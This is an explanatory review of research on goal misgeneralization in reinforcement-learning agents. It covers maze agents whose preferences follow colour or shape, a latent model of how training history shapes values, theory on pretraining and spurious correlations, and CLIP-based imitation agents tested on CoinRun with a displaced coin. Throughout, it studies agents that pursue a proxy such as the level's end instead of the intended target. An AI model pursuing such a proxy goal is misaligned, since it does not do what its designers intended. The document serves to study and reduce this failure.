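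On average, shape influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, but the strength of individual shapes and colours varied widely. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. Agents trained on black objects generalized by shape.

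Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. To test whether this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if their first goal had included it, even though it was absent from the second stage.

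Earlier goals also affected what agents learned next. After training on a red diamond, an agent that moved on to a red cross valued red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they shared none.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences by replacing the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulating how training changes those ten numbers.

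An object is represented by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 under "red", a 1 under "cross" and zeros elsewhere. The agent's ten latent numbers form a vector $w$, and the value it places on an object is

$$v(\phi)=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

The saliency matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns to value each feature. Its diagonal entries mainly control how fast a feature gains value, and the other entries allow training on one feature to affect another. The matrix is the same for all agents, while $w$ depends on an agent's training. Given objects $a$ and $b$, the agent chooses $a$ with probability

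$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither object.

To simulate training on a goal $g$ without a distractor, the model considers the probability $p$ of pursuing it, which is $e^{v_g}/(e^{v_g}+1)$. It then adjusts $w$ in small steps to increase $p+\tau h(p)$. The term $h(p)$ is the entropy, which is largest when the choice is a coin flip, so the constant $\tau$ stops the goal's value from growing forever. The direction of each step is given by the gradient

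$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g .$$

Every step is thus along the same direction, $S^{T}\phi_g$, and the steps shrink to nothing when $v_g$ reaches $1/\tau$. If training starts with the goal at value $v_g^{\rm old}$ and runs until then, the value of any other object $\phi'$ changes by

$$\Delta v(\phi')=\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g^{\rm old}\right)\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}.$$

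The matrix $SS^{T}$ therefore measures the similarity between objects. Training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity to it, and can lower the value of an object whose similarity is negative. A second stage of training repeats the calculation, starting from the final $w$ of the first stage.

The diagonal of Brown and Young's fitted $SS^{T}$ gives the strength of each feature: 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 each for a ring and a plus, and 3.5 for a diamond, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross by 63% as much as that of the red cross itself, and the value of a red diamond by only 29%, so the agent follows shape. Training on a red diamond raises the values of a red cross and a blue diamond by about 42% as much as its own, so the formula predicts almost no preference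 between matching colour and matching shape. The actual agent favoured red more clearly than the formula predicts.

The same formula explains why earlier goals persist. Training on a red cross reduces the value of a blue diamond by only 8% of what the red cross gains, so most of an earlier preference for blue diamonds survives. The formula also explains why an earlier goal can limit learning of a new one. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, the red cross starts 42% of the way to its final value, so training stops sooner and the cross shape gains less value.

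Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and a starting value for $w$, 57 numbers in total, by simulating the training of every agent and adjusting these numbers until the predicted choices matched the observed ones. They measured the fit by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The model scored 0.151, against 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.092 for the best possible set of fixed object values fitted to each agent separately. A version that used only the last stage scored 0.204, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model, so order effects exist but account for little of the variation.

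The model also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages of training after being fitted only to agents with one. It scored 0.185, compared with 0.378 for uniform guessing (lower is better). This is good evidence that preferences depend on training history in a regular way, at least for this network in these mazes.

### Why colour wins in one study and shape in the other

The two studies seem to disagree on whether agents trained from scratch follow colour or shape. The choice of objects could explain much of the disagreement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared a line with a gem, whereas Brown and Young averaged over several shapes, of which the cross was by far the strongest. In Brown and Young's fitted numbers, both red and blue are stronger than a diamond. If they had used only red and blue diamonds, they might have reported that agents usually follow colour.

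The colours differ too. Yellow is made of red and green, so a red line partly matches the yellow training target. In Brown and Young's mazes, red, green and blue each use a single colour channel, and no test colour is a component of another. The pictures are also larger, at 128 by 128 pixels, though each object covers only 16 by 16.

The difference between the networks is another possible cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the IMPALA design from the original maze experiments, while Brown and Young used a standard network with three convolutional layers. Brown and Young attribute their result to CNNs' bias towards shape and cite two studies of image classifiers. Both suggest that networks learn this bias from their training data. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, found that an untrained CNN matched objects by colour 42% of the time and by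 shape 38%. Teaching it categories based on shape gave it a shape bias, and teaching it categories based on colour gave it a colour bias with less data. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often image classifiers matched objects by shape rather than colour. During training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average rose from 45% to 63% on one set of test images and from 59% to 96% on another. Brown and Young's agents had no such training, so these results don't explain why the agents favoured shape.

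Other classifiers trained from scratch favour colour. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on simple images in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label equally well. All three network designs relied on colour far more than on any other cue, with little variation across ten random starts. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how easily each feature could be read out of the untrained network.

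This suggests testing the disagreement between the maze studies by measuring how easily colour and shape can be read out of each untrained maze network for the objects it will see. Small coloured crosses may be much easier to tell apart by shape than a thin line and a gem. The feature a model relies on most also seems to depend on the type of image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reports that models for ordinary photographs rely most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

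Nobody has yet run both networks on both sets of objects, so the cause is still unknown. The choice of objects seems the most likely cause, since Brown and Young's results reverse when a diamond replaces a cross. A study of pretrained encoders may therefore find a result with one pair of objects that doesn't hold for another, even if it uses many seeds.

### From earlier goals to pretrained encoders

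A network's early learning still influenced its choices after it had learned to do something else well, and training on the later reward did not remove preferences that didn't lower that reward. This makes it more plausible that pretraining could affect an agent's goal. Training on CoinRun might likewise build on what a pretrained encoder has already learned.

Brown and Young first trained their agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching blue diamonds. The agents then kept the whole network, including the part that chooses actions. An encoder trained on images or captions, however, has never been rewarded for reaching anything, and the part of the agent that chooses actions usually starts from random weights. So the experiments can't show whether learning to recognize an object makes an agent more likely to pursue it.

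In Brown and Young's model, earlier reinforcement learning changes $w$, the agent's current values. Pretraining on images would more plausibly change $S$, which determines how readily the agent comes to value each feature. They fitted only one $S$, for one network that always started from random weights. Fitting another $S$ for agents with a pretrained encoder, on the same objects, would show directly whether pretraining makes some features easier to value.

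Brown and Young also trained each agent with only a single seed. Their averages are fairly reliable because many agents share each feature, but a surprising preference in one agent could come from its seed. Pretrained encoders vary as well. The 15 classifiers of Ritter and colleagues had almost identical accuracy but differed in how strongly they favoured shape. When the researchers froze a classifier and trained a second network on its outputs, that network took on the classifier's degree of shape bias. Image pretraining therefore passed on a preference between cues, though in a system that labels pictures and has no goal to reach. Two agents could likewise inherit different biases from encoders that differ only in their pretraining seed.

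## What theory and image classification predict about pretraining

Image classifiers can fail much as CoinRun agents do. If most of the waterbirds in a set of training photographs are on water, a classifier may learn to recognize the water instead of the bird. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and its link with the label a spurious correlation. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a spurious correlation can be perfect, as it is between the coin and the right end of the level in CoinRun training. Researchers have tested pretraining far more often on classifiers than on agents in these games, with mixed results.

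Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separate two reasons why a model may do badly on data that differ from its training data. It may extrapolate poorly, for instance if it trained only on daytime photographs and then has to classify ones taken at night. Or the training data may be biased. If 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model will probably use the setting as a cue, and do badly once the correlation reverses. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can reduce failures of extrapolation but not failures caused by biased data.

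New backgrounds in CoinRun require the agent to extrapolate, while the coin's fixed position at the right end of every training level is a bias in the data. The rule therefore suggests that a pretrained encoder would help an agent play levels that look unfamiliar, but would not stop it from running past a coin placed elsewhere.

### What the starting weights can change

The argument for the rule uses logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. It multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight vector $w$, and the sign of the result gives the predicted label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Training minimizes the loss

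$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^{\top}x}\right)$$

by gradient descent from initial weights $w_{\rm init}$. Without pretraining these are random. With pretraining they come from earlier data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions:

- All training inputs lie in a subspace $W$ that has fewer dimensions than the input space. This means that some features never vary in training, or vary only together.
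- The loss has a minimum.

With a suitable learning rate, the weights then converge to

$$\hat w = w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\rm init},$$

where $w^{*}$ lies in $W$ and depends only on the training data. The second term is the part of the initial weights perpendicular to $W$. It survives because every step of gradient descent is a weighted sum of training inputs, so no step ever leaves $W$. Within $W$ the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

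The surviving part contributes nothing on a new input inside $W$, so the pretrained classifier gives the same answer there as one that started from random weights, and the two can differ only outside $W$. In the cats and dogs example, the training data already contain some indoor dogs and outdoor cats. Changing their proportions creates no new kind of input, so by this argument pretraining cannot help.

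### Tinted photographs and 64 faces

Pretrained models tend to be more accurate overall, so a fair test has to account for skill, as it does with coin rates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plot accuracy on the changed data against accuracy on the original data for many models trained from scratch. After rescaling, the points lie close to a straight line. A pretrained model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on the changed data minus the value on the line for a model with the same accuracy on the original data.

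The study compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch, all on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model exceeded the prediction by more than 1.80 percentage points. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. On a test set of sketches, some of the same models exceeded the prediction by a wide margin.

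A more controlled experiment made four artificial changes between the training and test images. In the first, half the training images had a colour tint specific to their class and the rest had a random tint, while all test images had random tints. In the second, 500 classes were rare in training and common in testing. Only the other two changes introduced kinds of image that were absent from training, one by adding tints only in testing and the other by turning the test images upside down. Pretrained models, including CLIP, had almost no effective robustness to the first two changes and substantial effective robustness to the other two. Three ways of fine-tuning gave the same pattern.

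The evidence from natural images is more limited. Cohen-Wang and colleagues sorted sketches and other artistic renditions by whether they could pass for ImageNet photographs. Pretraining helped much more with the images that could not, as the rule predicts. However, only 162 of 50,889 sketches and 588 of 30,000 renditions looked enough like ImageNet to test the other half of the rule.

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning dataset can be small and uniform as long as it is unbiased. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A hair color classifier can therefore use gender as a shortcut, which makes it fail on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole dataset gave it very little effective robustness. They then took 32 photographs of women and made a copy of each, changing only the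 hair color with an image editor. Fine-tuning on these 64 images produced an accurate model that was more robust than the one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. Models trained from scratch on such pairs were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy.

This probably works because the pretrained model already represents hair colour and needs only a little data to learn that hair colour is the relevant feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) supports this explanation with Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background can serve as a shortcut for identifying the type of bird. A network pretrained on ImageNet, with only its last layer retrained on balanced data, classified 88.2% of the images correctly in the group where it was least accurate. A larger network reached 94%, and training it further on the bird photographs barely changed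 the result.

For CoinRun, this suggests that a few levels with displaced coins could help a pretrained agent more than one trained from scratch. Agents trained from scratch already improved a lot when 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, so the difference should be easiest to see below 2%.

### A bias with no exceptions

The biased datasets in these experiments all contain exceptions, such as blond men or images with an unusual tint for their class, but standard CoinRun training has no levels with a displaced coin. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a change extrapolation if the test includes inputs that the training data could not reasonably have produced. A coin in the middle of a level is such an input, so the displaced-coin test involves both biased data and extrapolation, the combination for which their rule is least reliable.

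One of their additional experiments is consistent with this. When they gave 90% of the training images a class-specific tint instead of 50%, the pretrained models did show some effective robustness. Their explanation is that randomly tinted images had become so rare that the test was close to extrapolation, and that pretrained models may generalize better from the few that remained. No later study seems to have extended the experiment to 100%.

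If the training data fit more than one goal, pretraining could also make an agent more likely to learn the wrong one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an earlier finding about a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on a dataset without one. After fine-tuning, it was still highly sensitive to tennis balls, whereas a classifier trained from scratch was not. *LEVI* (2024) explains this for linear models, where fine-tuning cannot change the weight on a feature that never appears in the fine-tuning data.

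The theorem does not cover standard CoinRun training either, because a perfect coincidence violates its second assumption. If a cue is right in every training example, larger weights always fit slightly better, so the loss has no minimum and the weights keep growing. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. After enough training, the starting weights no longer affect this direction.

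A pretrained encoder gives the agent's last layer different inputs, so pretraining could still have an influence. It would have none if the inputs were fixed, as they are in the theorem.

### Two signals that always agree

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's last layer is linear and only has to choose between right (1) and left (−1). The encoder supplies a position signal of strength $a$, which points towards the end of the level, and a coin signal of strength $b$, which points towards the coin. In training the two always agree, so every input is $(a,b)$ or $(-a,-b)$. The weights fit the training data if

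$$a\,w_{\rm pos}+b\,w_{\rm coin}=1.$$

Infinitely many weights satisfy this equation. Some ignore the coin and others ignore position. Gradient descent from zero can only move along the direction $(a,b)$, and it finds the smallest solution:

$$w_{\rm pos}=\frac{a}{a^2+b^2},\qquad w_{\rm coin}=\frac{b}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Each signal's share of the score is its weight multiplied by the signal, which is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ for position and $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ for the coin. When the coin is to the left and the end is to the right, the agent follows the signal with the larger share.

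| Position signal $a$ | Coin signal $b$ | Position's share | Coin's share | Choice when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | end of the level |
| 3 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.31 | end of the level |
| 6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | end of the level |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | coin |

All four agents fit the training data perfectly. The first agent's encoder could stand for one trained from scratch, and the last agent's for a pretrained one that represents objects more strongly than places. Replacing the first encoder with the last changes the agent's goal, even though the training data and rewards stay the same. The second and third encoders also represent the coin more strongly than the first does, but they leave the goal unchanged. In the second, the coin signal is still weaker than the position signal, and in the third, the position signal has doubled as well.

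The effect therefore depends on the encoder and the task together. An encoder that favours objects over places would help in CoinRun, where the designer wants the agent to get the coin, but would hurt in a game where the designer wants it to reach a place.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. They show that the max-margin classifier minimizes a sum of terms $v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $v_k$ is its reliance on direction $k$ in the encoder's output and $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along that direction. Relying on a high-variance direction adds less to this sum, so the classifier is biased toward such directions. Whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, removes this bias. It made classifiers more robust on artificial data in which the spurious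 cue matched the label 90% of the time. It would not help in the two-signal example, because the data there vary only along $(a,b)$, and rescaling that one direction does not change the shares of position and coin.

It's hard to measure $a$ and $b$ in a real encoder. They are a simple version of availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use a feature. They play a similar role to the feature strengths that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability has no unique mathematical definition, but size is one practical measure. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label equally well. The network relied more on the larger object, and if that object was large enough, it did so even when the object predicted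 the label less reliably. In CoinRun, the end wall is much larger than the coin.

### Evidence that pretraining changes the preferred cue

The closest counterpart to the displaced-coin test is an experiment on language models in *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models to sort sentences into two classes. In training, a grammatical rule and a superficial one always gave the same answer. For example, the main verb ended in "-ing" in exactly those sentences where "the" came before "a". In the test sentences, the two rules gave different answers. Warstadt and colleagues repeated this for 20 pairs of rules, using models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words and RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

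The models with little pretraining could represent the grammatical rules, since they learned them when nothing else fitted the data. When superficial rules also fitted, they followed those instead. Only RoBERTa-base preferred grammar with some regularity, and it was also the largest model, so the amount of pretraining text may not be the whole reason. Still, pretraining changed which rule the models preferred when the fine-tuning data fitted both perfectly. In terms of the two-signal example, $b$ rose above zero early in pretraining but exceeded $a$ only much later. Likewise, an encoder that can recognize coins may be far from making an agent prefer them.

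Pretraining also changes which cues image classifiers use, though not always for the better. According to *ModelDiff* (2022), classifiers trained from scratch on Waterbirds used yellow as a cue for land birds. Pretraining on ImageNet removed this shortcut but led classifiers to use human faces as a cue for land birds instead. Burgert and colleagues found that pretraining made classifiers of satellite and aerial images rely slightly more on shape and less on texture and colour. On medical images, it increased reliance on shape in one dataset and on texture in another. The effect also depends on the pretraining images. In *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025), a network pretrained on line drawings relied more on shape, even after fine-tuning on colour images.

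Some shortcuts survive pretraining, as the rule of thumb predicts. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained network on Waterbirds and CelebA, and its predictions on test images were still closer to the shortcut than to the correct label. By their measure of availability, the shortcut was also easier to learn. Pretraining did remove the yellow shortcut in *ModelDiff*, so the rule doesn't hold for every cue, even within one dataset. The two-signal example allows for both results, since the shortcut may or may not remain the stronger signal after pretraining.

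### From a classifier to an agent

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. It used PPO, the algorithm behind the original CoinRun agents, to train the language model GPT-2 to continue film reviews. GPT-2 earned a reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text otherwise. A spurious feature, such as the word "review", appeared alongside the target feature.

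Cruz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with reinforcement learning on data in which a target feature and a spurious feature always coincided. On prompts that separated the two, the model earned more reward if the target was the easier feature to extract from the pretrained model. Harder targets needed more training examples that contradicted the spurious feature. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, these examples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the data. The preference for features that are easier to extract therefore isn't limited to supervised learning. But the study varied the features and not the pretraining, and a prompt in which both features are present from the start is simpler than a level of CoinRun.

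A policy network could depart from the linear calculation if training also adjusts the encoder, because $a$ and $b$ would then change. The adjustments tend to be largest for signals that the last layer already uses, so a small early advantage for position could grow. Freezing the encoder prevents this. Nonlinearity could also cause a departure. Hermann and colleagues found that a single nonlinear layer was enough to make a network overuse the more available feature, and that additional layers made this worse. Linear models were relatively unbiased in their experiments, but the two features sometimes disagreed there, so the models could learn how reliable each one was.

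Reinforcement learning also differs from image classification because the agent's behaviour determines what it learns from. An agent that happens to drift right early in training collects its first coins that way, and the reward reinforces whatever led it there. The CoinRun screen shows only the part of the level around the character, so the coin is missing from most frames, and even an agent whose goal is the coin has to learn to run right in them. Position is a useful signal for nearly the whole level, while the coin is useful only for the last few steps, and no encoder can remove that advantage. The agent could still learn to turn towards a coin once it comes into view, and a strong coin signal would make that easier.

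Imitation is closer to the linear case, because predicting the expert's actions is a classification problem and the agent's own early behaviour does not affect the training data. Frames with a visible coin are still scarce.

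## Agents with pretrained image-text encoders on CoinRun and mazes

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on pretrained encoders in these tests, training imitation agents on CoinRun and both mazes. In their main comparison, every agent had the same pretrained visual encoder and a correct instruction, such as "The goal is to collect the coin." Some agents received the instruction as text, and these often failed once the target had moved. Others received a running score of how well the screen matched the instruction and did better on all three tests.

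### The text-conditioned baseline

The agents that received text use InstructRL, a design that *Instruction-Following Agents with Multimodal Transformer* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced for robot arms. It learns by imitation, although its name suggests reinforcement learning. Its encoder is M3AE, an image-text model pretrained to predict hidden parts of both pictures and their captions. M3AE was trained on millions of captioned pictures from the web and on plain text from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

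InstructRL cuts an image into patches, turns the patches and the words of the instruction into vectors, and runs them all through M3AE together. The instruction can therefore affect how M3AE encodes the image. A second network, the policy, takes M3AE's outputs for the last four time steps and the agent's past actions, and predicts the expert's next action. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, M3AE stays frozen and only a small network attached to its output learns from the game.

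Instructions clearly affect InstructRL's performance on robot tasks. Across ten tasks in the RLBench simulator, Liu and colleagues report a success rate of 93.8% with instructions and 59.4% without them. In another task, the robot has to press coloured buttons in an order given only in the instruction. After ten demonstrations of each variation, InstructRL succeeded 97.8% of the time with instructions from its training data and 81.5% of the time with new ones.

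An agent has to use the instruction to imitate an expert that presses buttons in a different order each time, but an agent in CoinRun can ignore the instruction because it never changes. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues describe this lack of variation as the main weakness of text-conditioned agents.

### From an instruction to a running score

Their alternative is called ARP, for adaptive return-conditioned policy. It keeps M3AE as the visual encoder but no longer gives the policy the text. Instead, CLIP compares the instruction $x$ with the screen $o_t$ at every time step, and the cosine similarity of the two vectors becomes the reward $r_t$. For each step of a demonstration, Kim and colleagues add up the rewards from that step to the end:

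$$R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T .$$

This sum is the return. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from recent screens, actions and returns. It also learns to predict the return, which encourages it to use that number.

In a test level the future rewards are unknown, so the agent starts with a target. Kim and colleagues set the target at the 90th percentile of the returns in the demonstrations. After each step the agent subtracts the reward it has just received:

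$$R_{t+1}=R_t-r_t .$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the target is 25 and CLIP gives 0.25 to a screen without a coin and 0.30 to a screen with one. After ten steps, the remaining target is 22.5 if no coin was in view and 22.0 if one was in view throughout. The gap is small, but the policy has the returns from the last four steps, so it can in principle detect whether the match is improving.

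In the demonstrations, the match improves as the expert nears the coin, and the policy can learn to link this improvement with the expert's last few moves. If the coin is in the middle of a test level, the match should improve there too. A policy that relies on the return will then act as the expert did next to the coin, while one that relies on position will keep running. Training doesn't force the policy to rely on the return, because position also predicts the expert's actions.

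If the rewards are positive, a long episode adds up to a higher return than a short one, even if the agent spent the extra time stuck behind a wall. A high return therefore doesn't show by itself that the agent succeeded, and the change in return from step to step is more useful.

The similarity score can also be wrong. *Overcoming Reward Model Noise in Instruction-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that cosine similarity between an agent's behaviour and an instruction is prone to false positives, meaning high scores for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. A reinforcement learning agent can learn to repeat behaviour that was wrongly rewarded. ARP is less exposed to this because it always learns from the expert's actions, but a false positive can still mislead it in a test level.

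### Two losses for adapting CLIP

CLIP was trained mostly on photographs and other web images, which look little like CoinRun, so Kim and colleagues also tested ARP with a fine-tuned CLIP. They froze CLIP's original weights, added a small trainable network to each of its image and text encoders, and trained these networks on the demonstrations with two losses.

The first loss is meant to make the score change smoothly and track progress towards the goal:

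$$L_{\rm VIP}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(o_1,x)\right]+\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(r(o_t,x)+1-\gamma\,r(o_{t+1},x)\right)\right].$$

$\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later steps slightly less weight. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the exponent in the second term is roughly 1 minus the rise in the score from one frame to the next, so a rising score lowers the loss. Because of the exponential, a fall in the score raises the loss more than an equal rise lowers it, so a steady climb gives a lower loss than a jagged one. Kim and colleagues describe the first term as drawing the opening frame and the instruction together. With the sign printed in the paper, minimizing that term would push them apart, so the formula is probably missing a minus sign.

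The second loss, $L_{\rm IDM}$, comes from predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive frames. Background textures don't help with this prediction, so the fine-tuned encoder should learn to ignore them. The total loss is $L_{\rm VIP}+\beta L_{\rm IDM}$, with $\beta = 1.5$ for CoinRun and $\beta = 2.0$ for the mazes.

Fine-tuning could make the score track the same proxy that the policy may learn. The coin is at the right end of the level in every CoinRun demonstration, so a score that rises whenever the character moves right satisfies the first loss as well as one that rises as the character gets closer to the coin. Kim and colleagues plot the score over example episodes and find that it generally rises as the agent approaches the target, in both training and test levels. Fine-tuning makes the rise smoother and steeper.

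The CoinRun curves can't show which of the two the score tracks, because the character starts at the far left and usually has to move right to reach even a displaced coin. The Maze I curves have a similar weakness. The mouse starts in the bottom left corner, so the cheese is always above it or to its right, and approaching the cheese usually also brings the mouse closer to the top right corner.

### Demonstrations, levels and scores

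Kim and colleagues collected demonstrations from expert agents, which they trained with phasic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. They trained an expert for each task on 500 levels for 200 million time steps. They then recorded 500 episodes in CoinRun and 1,000 in each maze, and trained each imitation agent three times.

Kim and colleagues tested the agents on 1,000 other levels with new layouts and visual themes. In CoinRun and Maze I, the target was also in a random place. In Maze II, the intended target was the red diagonal line, not the yellow gem. They changed the games to produce images of 256 by 256 pixels, which suit the pretrained models better. The larger images probably also reduce a problem that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in the original Maze II, where shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels often erased the line.

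All scores for the games are expert-normalized. On training levels, Kim and colleagues divided the agent's success rate by that of the expert that supplied the demonstrations. On test levels, they divided it by the success rate of a second expert, trained with the target in its new places. If the second expert gets the coin in 90% of test levels, a score of 72% means that the agent got it in about 65%.

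### Results on the three standard tests

ARP with frozen CLIP scored higher than InstructRL on the test levels of all three games, and fine-tuning CLIP raised the scores further. On training levels, InstructRL and ARP with frozen CLIP did about equally well. Kim and colleagues show InstructRL's results on these tests only in a bar chart without numbers, so the exact gain over InstructRL is hard to state.

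For ARP with fine-tuned CLIP they give the following means and standard deviations over three runs.

| Test | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 90.28% ± 1.59 | 72.36% ± 3.48 |
| Maze I | 75.47% ± 2.33 | 36.13% ± 0.78 |
| Maze II | 64.18% ± 3.62 | 40.95% ± 2.97 |

With frozen CLIP, ARP scored 89.58% on CoinRun's training levels and 63.32% on its test levels. Fine-tuning CLIP raised the test score by 9 points and hardly changed the training score. The gain is large compared with the spread between runs, although three runs give only a rough estimate of that spread.

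Even the best agents did poorly in the mazes. In Maze I they reached the displaced cheese only about a third as often as an expert that had trained with displaced cheese. In Maze II the agents scored only 64% on levels like those in the demonstrations, where there was no second object to choose, so many of their test failures may come from a lack of skill and have nothing to do with colour or shape. The drop from training to test levels is a better sign of a wrong goal than the test score alone, and it is largest in Maze I, where the proxy is a place. But the training and test scores are divided by different experts' scores, and the test levels also look different, so the drop can reflect more than a wrong goal.

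### Objects and instructions that were new

If ARP agents use the match between screen and instruction, they might also respond to an instruction that names a different object. Kim and colleagues tested this on agents trained only with the coin, replacing it with a blue gem in a random place and changing the instruction to "The goal is to collect the blue gem." InstructRL scored 63.99%, ARP with frozen CLIP 77.05% and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP 79.06%. Frozen CLIP's 13-point lead over InstructRL is much larger than the spread between runs, but the further 2 points from fine-tuning are well within it.

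Oddly, every agent did better with the gem than with the coin it had trained on. ARP's score rose from 63.32% to 77.05% with frozen CLIP, and from 72.36% to 79.06% with fine-tuned CLIP. InstructRL's score must have risen too, since its score on the coin was below ARP's 63.32%. It seems unlikely that three agents that had only collected coins were better at pursuing blue gems than coins.

A more likely explanation is that the expert trained on the gem levels succeeded less often than the one trained on displaced coins. Dividing by a lower expert score would give a higher normalized score for the same success rate. In their grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't rely on an expert's skill, because they can calculate the best possible return from the shortest path to the cheese. Accidental pickups may also account for much of InstructRL's 63.99%. The comparison between the three methods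 is more reliable than the scores themselves, because all three share the same expert.

Another test, Maze III, contained a yellow gem, a red diagonal line and a red straight line, and the agent's instruction was to reach the red diagonal line. InstructRL scored 21.21%, ARP with frozen CLIP 33.33% and ARP with fine-tuned CLIP 38.38%. An agent that could reach any of the objects and picked one at random would succeed a third of the time. ARP therefore did better than InstructRL but was far from following the instruction reliably. The paper doesn't break down the failures by object, so it's unclear whether InstructRL's agents went for the yellow gem, as the original maze agents did, or got lost in the maze.

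It is also slightly unclear what the Maze III agents trained on. According to the paper, they trained on demonstrations from Maze II, with a yellow line. The code page from Kim and colleagues instead lists levels with a red line and a yellow gem, which would have shown the agents that shape mattered more than colour. But the same page offers one set of demonstrations for both mazes, so the listing is probably a mistake.

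### Giving the agent a picture of the goal

Kim and colleagues tested whether ARP's advantage came from the goal information or from the form in which the agent received it. They used goal images, which show the target in its new place and so contain information that the instruction lacks. One version of InstructRL received a goal image at every time step. In a version of ARP, the reward was the similarity between the current screen and the goal image, as measured by CLIP's image encoder.

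The version with the running reward did better on the test levels of all three games. Ordinary ARP, which had only the written instruction and used CLIP to compare it with the screen at every step, did about as well as the version that computed its reward from the goal image. It also beat the version of InstructRL with a goal image in all three games, even though that image came from the test level.

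This makes it less likely that InstructRL failed merely because M3AE couldn't connect the word "coin" to the object, since a goal image doesn't require that connection. It also suggests that an imitation agent can more easily use a signal that changes during the episode. In CoinRun and Maze I, however, the goal images used in training presumably always showed the target in its usual place, so training put no more pressure on the policy to learn from the picture than from the instruction.

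### A robot arm and a displaced cup

Kim and colleagues ran one experiment outside games, using a simulated task called Pick Up Cup in which a robot arm must grasp and lift a red cup. The cup stood in a region covering 80% of the table in the 100 training demonstrations, and in the remaining 20% during testing. They trained each agent with four random seeds and measured the plain success rate over 500 episodes.

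The baseline was MV-MWM, an agent that received no instruction and learned its own visual representation by filling in hidden parts of camera images from the task. The ARP agent learned its visual representation the same way but also received the return from CLIP. With frozen CLIP, ARP did about as well as the baseline in both training and testing. With fine-tuned CLIP, success in the new region rose from 20.37% to 50.93%.

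The frozen CLIP score gave no benefit in robot manipulation, so adding a pretrained model was evidently not enough. Kim and colleagues suggest that manipulation requires finer control than the games do. The score compares a whole image with a sentence, so moving a gripper slightly nearer to a cup may barely change it.

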